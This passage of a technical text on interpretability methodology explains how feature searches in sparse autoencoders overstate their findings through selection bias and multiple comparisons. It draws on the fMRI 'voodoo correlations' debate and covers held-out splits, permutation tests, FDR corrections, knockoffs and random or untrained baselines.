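Brain researchers made the same mistake with a similar table. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. A study of personality might scan 15 people and correlate each voxel with their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The voxels correspond to features, the people to examples and the questionnaire scores to labels.

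Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many published correlations were higher than the measurements should allow. Measurement noise limits the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

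The reliability of personality scales is rarely above 0.8, and that of voxel measurements is rarely above about 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore give a measured correlation of about 0.74, yet the literature contained values such as 0.88 and 0.96.

To find out why, they wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and received details about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the behavioural measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 studies.

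Vul and colleagues showed that this procedure can produce high correlations from pure noise. They simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, kept the voxels that passed a significance threshold and averaged them, which gave a very high correlation and a convincing scatter plot. By the rule used in the first table, the best single voxel in such an experiment would typically reach a correlation of about 0.94. They also correlated the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, which does not help predict future prices.

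Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of them, at least one analysis used data that had been selected in a way that was not independent of the analysis. A further 14% gave too little information to judge. The researchers did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or the main claim may not have depended on it.

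One brain-imaging experiment shows how large the distortion can be. People judged pictures in two different tasks, and the researchers tried to work out the task and the type of picture from brain activity. They first chose voxels using all the data, then split the data into training and test halves. Accuracy was above 90% for both, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test half, accuracy fell to chance (50%) for the task and to about 75% for the type of picture, so the second finding was real but exaggerated. Splitting the data had not helped at first because the researchers had already used both halves to choose the voxels.

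A simulation in the same paper shows that reusing data can also bias a comparison other than the one used for selection. The simulated brain region responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to condition D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 runs, the region seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B, while a valid test would give that result in about five. Similarly, if a researcher finds an SAE feature by comparing sycophantic replies with hostile ones, the same sycophantic replies are not fair evidence that the feature responds more to sycophancy than to politeness.

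*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) disputed this criticism, arguing that testing every voxel with a suitable correction is a valid one-step method for finding regions with reliable correlations. This defends the claim that a correlation exists, but not its reported size. Vul and colleagues point out that nearly everyone reads a correlation as the size of an effect, while hardly anyone reads a $t$ value from a brain scan that way. Readers of SAE papers are likewise likely to treat the top feature's F1 or AUROC as a measure of how good that feature is.

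Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were inflated, but attributed most of the inflation to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. For example, a feature with a true correlation of 0.30, scored on 100 examples, passes a threshold of 0.40 about 14% of the time, and its average score when it passes is 0.45. Raising the threshold to exclude null features therefore makes the surviving scores more exaggerated. A correction for multiple tests reduces the number of false positives, but fresh data are still needed to estimate how good a selected feature is.

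The debate produced two remedies that also apply to SAEs. Researchers can choose the voxels without looking at the behavioural scores, for example by anatomy, or they can select voxels using one half of the data and measure on the other. *Nature Neuroscience* and *Nature Communications* committed to working with researchers on more robust methods in the 2017 editorial *Fostering reproducible fMRI research*, but the problem has persisted. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, repeated an earlier study of brain connections and personality and extended its statistics to show the effect of testing many connections.

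*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats missing corrections for multiple comparisons in neural network research as a form of estimation error. Estimation error is one of the paper's four ways an explanation can fail, and standard statistical practice can address it.

### How far scores fall in SAE studies

Measuring selection inflation requires a feature's score on both the data used to choose it and held-out data. SAE studies seldom report both. Simon and Zou, for example, give F1 only on the held-out proteins. These scores are free of selection inflation, but they do not show how large the inflation was on the data used for selection.

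*RumiFold* (2026), a language model trained to predict protein structures, comes with SAEs whose features are labelled only if they predict a concept well enough on held-out proteins. In one of its dictionaries, 13.7% of features pass. This pass rate is useful, but it does not show how far each feature's score fell on the held-out proteins.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features without using the labels, then selected 129 of them as related to the sentiment of film reviews. He reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier on these features, but he measured it on the training sentences, so part of it may be due to overfitting.

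MoRFI's steering gains fell slightly on the test questions, which is the closest result to a measured drop. Those gains are changes in the model's accuracy after an intervention, so they do not measure how far a ranking statistic such as F1 or correlation would fall.

The inflation in Simon and Zou's search was probably small for common concepts and larger for rare ones. They had 25,000 proteins for choosing features, but a concept could qualify with as few as 11 labelled regions. If a feature finds 70% of regions, the standard error of its recall is 0.01 with 1,000 regions and 0.14 with 11. When several features are similarly good, the larger error is enough to inflate the recall of the chosen one considerably. Averaging the drop in score over all concepts would hide this difference, so researchers would need to report each concept's drop and its number of labelled regions.

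## Statistical protection against chance matches

A chance match depends on coincidences in one set of labelled examples. Researchers can detect it by testing the top-ranked feature on other examples, or by working out how high the best of the same number of features would score if none were related to the concept.

### Held-out data

Before computing any scores, the researcher divides the labelled examples into a selection set and a held-out set. They use the selection set to choose everything that could depend on the labels: the layer, the pooling rule, the ranking statistic, the firing threshold and the feature. Then they score that feature once on the held-out set.

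Selection doesn't inflate the held-out score, because the held-out examples weren't used to choose the feature. The size of the dictionary also stops mattering, because only the chosen feature is tested. On 500 selection examples, the best of 16,384 null features typically reaches a correlation of 0.18. When that feature is tested on 500 held-out examples, its correlation will be more than 0.09 from zero only 5% of the time.

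The split has to keep related examples together. Baker, whose method labels patches of generated images, holds out 20% of the images rather than 20% of the patches, so no image has patches in both sets. The equivalent for text is splitting by document. Holding out whole sources, such as one forum out of five, is even stricter.

Some studies use separate data for more than two stages. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its data to train the SAE, 20% to pair each feature with a concept and 20% to test the pairing. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) choose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and compute every later estimate on another 1,755.

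Reusing the held-out set brings back the risk of chance matches. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of the search, and each version picks a feature that matches the concept only by chance. The researcher then tests all 20 features on the same held-out set at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one feature passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The researcher can avoid this by keeping a third set for the final score, or by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

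Baker's method uses the same held-out images to choose how many features to keep, up to 64, and to measure their accuracy. This makes the accuracy at the chosen number too high, but probably only slightly, because the method tries only about six options. Baker also tests the features separately on newly generated images.

Holding out data leaves fewer examples for the search and makes the final score less precise. With 100 held-out examples, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from 0.11 to 0.47.

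### Shuffling the labels

Label shuffling shows how high the best feature would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations:

1. Leave the table of activations as it is, and assign the labels to the examples in random order.
2. Repeat the whole search, including any choice of layer, threshold or statistic, and record the best score.
3. Do this $M$ times, and count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one. Call this number $c$.

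The p-value for the real winner is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{M+1}$$

Adding 1 treats the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) uses this formula with 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The study reran the entire analysis for each shuffle, including tuning the model's settings. If it had tuned the settings only for the real labels, they would have had more chances at a high score than the shuffled labels.

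Shuffling has the advantage of needing no formula for the highest chance score. *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* (2015) explains that the maximum over many voxels usually has no such formula, because voxels are strongly correlated. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so every shuffled search has the same overlap between features, the same many zeros and the same silent columns as the real one.

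Researchers can use the same method to test more than the top-scoring feature. They find the score that only 5% of the top scores from the shuffles exceed, and select every feature above it. According to *Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking* (2017), this gives strong control of the family-wise error rate, which means the chance of selecting even one null feature is at most 5%, whether or not other features respond to the concept.

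The ranking statistic should put features on a common scale, as correlation does. If features were ranked by mean difference, a few with very large activations would rank first in most of the searches with shuffled labels.

The brain-imaging researchers thought thousands of shuffles required a great deal of computation, but a simple SAE search is quick to repeat because the model has to process the texts only once. Correlating 16,384 features with 1,000 shuffled sets of labels on 1,000 texts takes about 16 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Searches that also retrain classifiers or compare many layers take longer.

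A small p-value does not correct the winner's score, which is still inflated.

### Shuffling related examples in blocks

Shuffling labels is valid only if the examples would be interchangeable when the feature is unrelated to the concept. Individual tokens don't meet this condition when all tokens in a text share a label. Shuffling their labels individually breaks up the long runs of identical labels that make high chance scores likely, so the top-ranked feature under the real labels looks better than it should. Shuffling labels between whole texts avoids this problem because all tokens in a text still share a label.

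The same problem arises when several outputs come from one prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features behind the stock phrases that small chat models use when asked about themselves. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective prompts and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe, and drew 100 replies to each. They compared introspective replies that contained the stock vocabulary with replies to the practical prompts. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, they divided the replies at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference in mean activation each time.

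They were right to record the largest difference from each shuffle, but they shuffled individual replies even though the two groups differ by prompt. If the activations for two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, chance differences between two groups of 20 prompts are about 4.6 times as large as this shuffling suggests. Keeping the 100 replies to each prompt together when shuffling would solve the problem, and there are about 138 billion ways to split 40 prompts into two groups of 20. They also ranked a different feature first from the one with the largest difference, so the test supports the first-ranked feature only if that feature's own difference exceeds the largest differences from the shuffles.

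Other data need other blocks:

- If labels vary within a text, as with binding sites along a protein, the researcher can slide each sequence of labels by a random number of positions and wrap it round at the end. This preserves the runs of positive labels.
- If positives are more common in some sources than in others, the researcher can shuffle only within each source. Otherwise a feature that merely identifies the source will beat the shuffled winners.
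- If each prompt has several graded versions, the researcher can shuffle the grades within each prompt. This is still too lenient for CLiF, whose successive rewrites can accumulate random changes.

Blocks reduce the number of possible arrangements. Six texts, three of them positive, allow only 20 arrangements, so even a perfect feature cannot get a p-value below 0.05.

### Bonferroni

Corrections for multiple tests start from a p-value for each feature. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of features. For 16,384 features at 5%, each needs a p-value below

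$$\frac{0.05}{16{,}384} \approx 0.000003$$

Each null feature passes with at most this probability, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. This bound comes from adding the probabilities, so it holds however the features depend on one another. The table shows how far from zero a correlation has to be to pass.

| Features tested | 100 examples | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
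| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 131,072 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction makes weak features harder to detect. With 1,000 examples and 16,384 features, a feature with a true correlation of 0.20 passes about 96% of the time, but one with a true correlation of 0.10 passes only about 7% of the time. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when features overlap. Shuffling accounts for the overlap, so it usually gives a slightly lower threshold.

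The usual approximations are poor for p-values this small when a feature is zero on most texts. Exact tests based on counting avoid this problem. If half of 1,000 texts contain the concept, a feature that fires on fewer than 20 texts cannot pass a two-sided exact test at the corrected level, even if it fires only on texts that contain the concept. The researcher can therefore drop such features before looking at the labels and divide 0.05 by the number that remain.

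### Benjamini-Hochberg

Carlson shows why some correction is necessary with an example of 10,000 features, 100 of which respond to an experimental treatment. If every feature is tested at the 5% significance level and all 100 pass, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass by chance. About 83% of the researcher's roughly 595 discoveries would then be false.

Bonferroni would remove nearly all the false discoveries but might also remove many of the 100. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts some null features in exchange for finding more real ones. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null features among those selected. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

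$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

and selects the first $k$ features, where $q$ is the target FDR. In this invented example, $m = 10$ and $q = 0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.21 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

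The fourth-ranked feature is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure selects the first four features, including the third, whose p-value is above its limit. The Bonferroni correction would select only the two features with p-values below 0.005, and testing without a correction would select five.

The limits work because about $m \times kq/m = kq$ null features should have p-values below $kq/m$ by chance. If $k$ features fall below that limit, the expected share of null features among them is about $q$. In Carlson's example, a target of 5% would select about five null features alongside the 100 real ones, if all 100 have small enough p-values.

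This guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or to depend on one another in certain ways. Carlson thinks these assumptions are implausible for SAE features, whose dependence is complicated and unknown. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli keeps the guarantee under any dependence, but it divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 features. A target of 10% then requires the same p-value limits as a target of just under 1% without the division.

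Carlson instead limits the chance of selecting $k$ or more null features, for a small $k$ that the researcher chooses. With $k = 5$ and a 5% level, the list contains at most four null features with 95% confidence. His procedure resamples the data to estimate how the features vary together, and he proves that it works in large samples even when features far outnumber texts.

An FDR applies to the whole list of selected features, so the choice of list matters. If a researcher selects 100 features at an FDR of 10% and then discusses the three most surprising, on average more than 10% of those three may be null, because surprising results are more likely to be chance matches. Guo and colleagues apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately within each of eleven tasks, which controls the FDR for each task's list.

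### How HypotheSAEs tests its findings

Holding out data makes the correction much milder, because only the selected features need testing. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use this in HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. It works as follows:

1. Convert each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text, and train an SAE with roughly 1,000 features on these.
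2. On the training texts, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4o, describe each feature in words, for example "asks a question directly to the reader".
4. Have a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, mark which held-out texts fit each description. Predict the outcome from all 20 descriptions together, and count those with a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

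| Dataset | Outcome | Training texts | Validation | Held out | Significant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 |
| Speeches in Congress | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 |

Of the 60 descriptions, 45 passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. The threshold is 0.0025 because the held-out texts are used to test 20 descriptions. Testing all 1,000 features on one set of texts would have required a threshold of 0.00005.

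This test is demanding because it uses only the words of the description. Movva and colleagues prove that a description predicts the outcome nearly as well as its feature does if the two nearly always agree. A description can therefore fail because its feature was a chance match or because it was poorly worded. It can also fail because it overlaps with others, since the regression measures only what each description adds to the other 19. So the 15 failures may not all be chance matches.

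With thousands of held-out texts, even weak associations pass significance tests. The 15 significant descriptions of headlines had individual AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. For every feature, the researcher creates a synthetic copy without looking at the labels. The copy is related to the other features in the same way as the original. If the original predicts the labels no better than its copy, there is no reason to select the feature.

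The copies have to meet a strict condition: swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The researcher then fits one model to the originals and copies together and computes

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy. For a null feature, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W \le -t$ therefore estimates how many null features have $W \ge t$. The version called knockoff+ selects features with $W \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

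$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Knockoff+ adds 1 to the numerator of its estimated false discovery rate, so a 10% target requires at least ten selected features. It is therefore unsuitable for confirming a single top-ranked feature.

Enkhbayar used knockoff+ and 4,096 labelled sentences to select his 129 sentiment features from an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. He drew copies of the 512 most active features from a normal distribution with the same covariances, then fitted a logistic regression to the features and their copies, 1,024 columns in all. With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158. At most 11 features could have had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have raised the ratio above 0.10.

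Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second conclusion does not follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of evidence, and his figures suggest that some did. $W$ was positive for 332 features, so it was negative for at most 180. If null features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, at most about 180 of the positive ones are null. That leaves at least 150 or so that carry information about sentiment, more than the roughly 128 in his 25%.

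Knockoffs also test a different null hypothesis from the one in a ranking, namely that a feature adds no information about the labels beyond what all the other features provide. If two features respond to praise in nearly the same way, each adds little to the other, and knockoffs may select neither, although both match the concept. Someone looking for the feature that best matches a concept would want to know about both.

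The FDR guarantee depends on how realistic the copies are. Enkhbayar writes that his approach makes no assumption of normality, but in his abstract he says it relies on a normal approximation to the activations. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas a normally distributed copy takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero. Two of his ten highest-ranked features, for example, fire on only 5% and 7% of sentences. Matching the covariances does not make such a feature interchangeable with its copy, so the true FDR could be above or below 10%. Even with perfect copies, the 10% would be an average over repeated studies, although he describes it as a maximum for these 129 features.

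Null features are expected to produce some negative values of $W$, which the method uses to set the threshold. A copy contains no information about sentiment that the original features lack, so noise is the likely reason when a copy gets a larger coefficient than its original. Enkhbayar instead interprets the most negative values, down to −0.445, as a sign that those features encode misleading patterns.

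The reported separation between selected and rejected features is no evidence either. Enkhbayar gives a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the two groups' values of $W$, but he selected the features for their high $W$. The same formula gives about 2.7 for the top quarter of a set of normally distributed random numbers compared with the rest. Enkhbayar also attributes the 77.4% training accuracy to a classifier on the selected features in one place, and to a classifier on all the features and their copies in another.

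Finally, the study excluded 98% of the dictionary from the start. Some reduction was necessary because estimating the covariances reliably takes more sentences than features. The study chose features by average activation, without using the labels, so the selection does not invalidate the test. However, this selection removes features that fire rarely, including any that respond only to an uncommon way of expressing an opinion.

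Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* compared knockoffs with an e-value method on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. The e-value method removes one feature at a time, measures the effect on the model, and builds up an e-value for each feature. If a feature has no effect, its e-value averages at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another, and the researcher can stop collecting data at any time.

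At a target of 5%, this method selected six of 89 candidates, and knockoffs with a normal approximation selected none. The comparison puts knockoffs at a disadvantage if Khera used knockoff+, which at 5% must select either at least 20 features or none. The two methods also test different things, one an effect on the model's output and the other an association with labels.

### Bootstrap stability and a second dataset

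A researcher can also repeat the search on bootstrap samples and count how often each feature ranks near the top. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this 500 times, using the top 50 as the cutoff. The counts show whether the top feature is clearly ahead or whether a slightly different sample would have ranked another feature first.

A bootstrap is poor protection against chance matches because it resamples the same examples. If a feature unrelated to sycophancy happens to fire on exactly the six sycophantic replies out of twelve, it will match the labels perfectly in every bootstrap sample that contains both kinds of reply, so its stability will be 100%. MoRFI's bootstrap has the same limitation.

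Testing a feature on new examples protects against chance matches. The strongest version of this test applies the same feature and threshold to a second dataset with different texts and preferably different labellers. A chance match will almost always fail. But a good feature may also score lower, because the concept is rarer in the new data or takes another form there, so a drop is harder to interpret than one on held-out data from the original source.

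### Training another SAE

A feature could also be an accident of training, because SAEs start from random weights and a different seed gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

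By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary, and larger dictionaries overlapped less.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They match features in a similar way, using only the decoder directions, and average the similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs on language models averaged about 0.80. This does not contradict the 30%, since an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below 0.7, and the models and training differed. The two papers disagree about which design is more consistent. TopK was more consistent in Song and colleagues' artificial data, while Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty more stable on a real model.

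A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be real. Paulo and Belrose found unshared features with clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Song and colleagues give a reason in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the later version of their paper. When an SAE had twice as many features as the artificial data contained, its features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra features gave each SAE several good candidates for one true feature, and the two SAEs ended up with different ones.

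In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features recurring across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict text. Features that do not recur have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But as a group they occupy much the same region of the activity space in every run, so the SAEs may be dividing one region in different ways. If the top-ranked feature does not recur, the concept may still be present in the model without having a fixed feature.

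Training another SAE does not by itself remove chance matches. If the winning feature recurs in the second dictionary, it will have nearly the same activations on the same texts, so a score that was high by chance will stay high. Recurrence shows that SAEs trained on this model learn the feature consistently. Testing whether the feature matches the concept also requires scoring it on new labelled examples.

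Checking a single feature only requires comparing its direction with every direction in the second dictionary, but training that dictionary can be expensive. Song and colleagues recommend the full comparison for people who design or publish SAEs, but accept that the money may be better spent elsewhere in one-off applications. Published SAEs can sometimes serve as the second dictionary if their seeds differ. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

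### A workable order of checks

A researcher with about 1,000 labelled texts or more could proceed as follows:

1. Split the texts by document or source, and write down which layers, statistics and thresholds the search will cover. Drop features that fire too rarely to pass any test.
2. Run the search on the selection set, then repeat all of it on shuffled labels, in blocks if texts are related. If the real winner does not stand out from the shuffled winners, collect more data.
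3. Use a bootstrap to see which features compete for first place, and keep a short list of them.
4. Score the short list once on the held-out set, dividing the significance level by the length of the list. Report each feature's score on both sets.
5. Test the features that pass on a second dataset.
6. If the claim is about how the model represents the concept, look for the feature in an SAE trained from another seed.

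With only a few hundred texts, splitting them can reduce statistical power too much. Suppose there are 200 texts, and one feature among 16,384 has a true correlation of 0.30 with the label. Testing every feature on all 200 texts with a Bonferroni correction finds that feature about 36% of the time. Choosing the top 20 features on one half and testing them on the other finds it about 21% of the time. In such cases, it is better to use all the texts to establish that an association exists, and to label new texts to measure its strength.

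None of these checks detects a feature that tracks a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself. The feature's association with the labels is real, so it scores higher than the best matches to shuffled labels, remains significant after the corrections and scores well on held-out texts. It can also recur in every SAE. A second dataset exposes it only if the correlate is missing there.

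*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier methods for generating hypotheses had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker, and the result was significant and accurate. But the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, and Republicans held it for most of the speeches in the data. The association reverses in sessions with a Democratic majority. Held-out speeches with the same imbalance would have confirmed the finding, however many there were.

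## What random dictionaries and untrained networks score

A match between a feature and a concept can be statistically real without depending on anything the SAE or the model learned. For example, positive film reviews contain the word "great" more often than negative ones. A language model gives every token its own vector, so even before training, its activations on "great" differ from those on other words. A feature that fires on "great" will therefore predict positive reviews on new data and pass a label-shuffling test.

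Researchers can check for this by running the same search on a system that has learned less. Replacing parts of the SAE with random values tests whether the SAE's training matters, and doing the same to the model's weights tests whether the model's training matters.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in the ordinary way and then trained three restricted versions on the same data:

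- In the frozen-decoder version, each feature's direction keeps its random starting value, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to guess which of 100 other texts activated it. For sparse probing, they picked the feature whose mean activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. This is the usual feature search, with mean difference as the ranking statistic. For causal editing, they replaced some feature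 values on a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

The baselines and trained SAEs have similar headline scores: 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores for sparse probing and causal editing come from different versions of the baseline. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces.

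| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so some of the other differences may also be real.

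Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, so a baseline could nearly match them by changing nothing.

### Which baseline is random where it counts

A feature's activation depends on the encoder, and two of the three baselines have a learned encoder. Only the baseline with a frozen random encoder tests whether a search over activations needs the SAE to learn anything. It does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. On sparse probing, it scored 0.05 to 0.12 below the trained SAEs. Guessing scores 0.50, so it still achieved roughly 60% to 80% of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing.

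Random directions can do this well because there are so many of them and the model's activity is uneven, varying more in some directions than in others. Suppose a concept has one direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity. If the activity varied equally in every dimension, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with it. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.55. The variation is certainly uneven. Explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions to reflect it.

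Korznikov and colleagues say that such features correlate with concepts "by chance", but chance is involved only in drawing the direction. Once drawn, the direction has a fixed relationship to the concept, so its score will hold up on new texts from the same source.

The soft-frozen decoder is the weakest of the three as a random baseline because it can still learn. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

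$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, nearly 30 times what is typical for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues defend this baseline by calculating that the probability of any of the 73,728 directions reaching a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match can be enough to detect a concept. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. This is better evidence that the learned part of the directions matters little for probing, although the encoder was still free to learn.

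### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activity vectors built from a known set of features, to test whether the SAEs would recover those features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Such a dictionary would usually have no feature for the concept being searched for, and the top-ranked feature would be whichever mixture came closest.

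TopK recovered the features much better than the other designs. The artificial features fired independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. They measured how similar each true feature was to its closest match in the dictionary. The average similarity was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on how many features it kept active, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

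On Gemma's real activity, frozen versions of TopK scored close to the trained one, as with the other designs. This does not settle whether TopK is better. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, but they also argue that good features and random ones can't be distinguished by the standard tests. If so, frozen versions would score well even if the trained TopK SAE had found the true features.

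### SAEs on untrained language models

The other comparison keeps the SAE's training and removes the model's. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at the very start of training
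- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- a control in which the trained model receives new random numbers for each token every time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent vector

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature had fired on marked tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored lower than the trained one.

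The control shows that the scores depend on consistent words. Its weights are trained, but it fails because it lacks consistent words. The untrained models have them and succeed even without useful weights.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features respond to. For each feature, they took the texts that activate it most and measured how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

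$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an $H$ of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an $H$ of 2.08. $H$ rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower and showed no such rise in the untrained ones.

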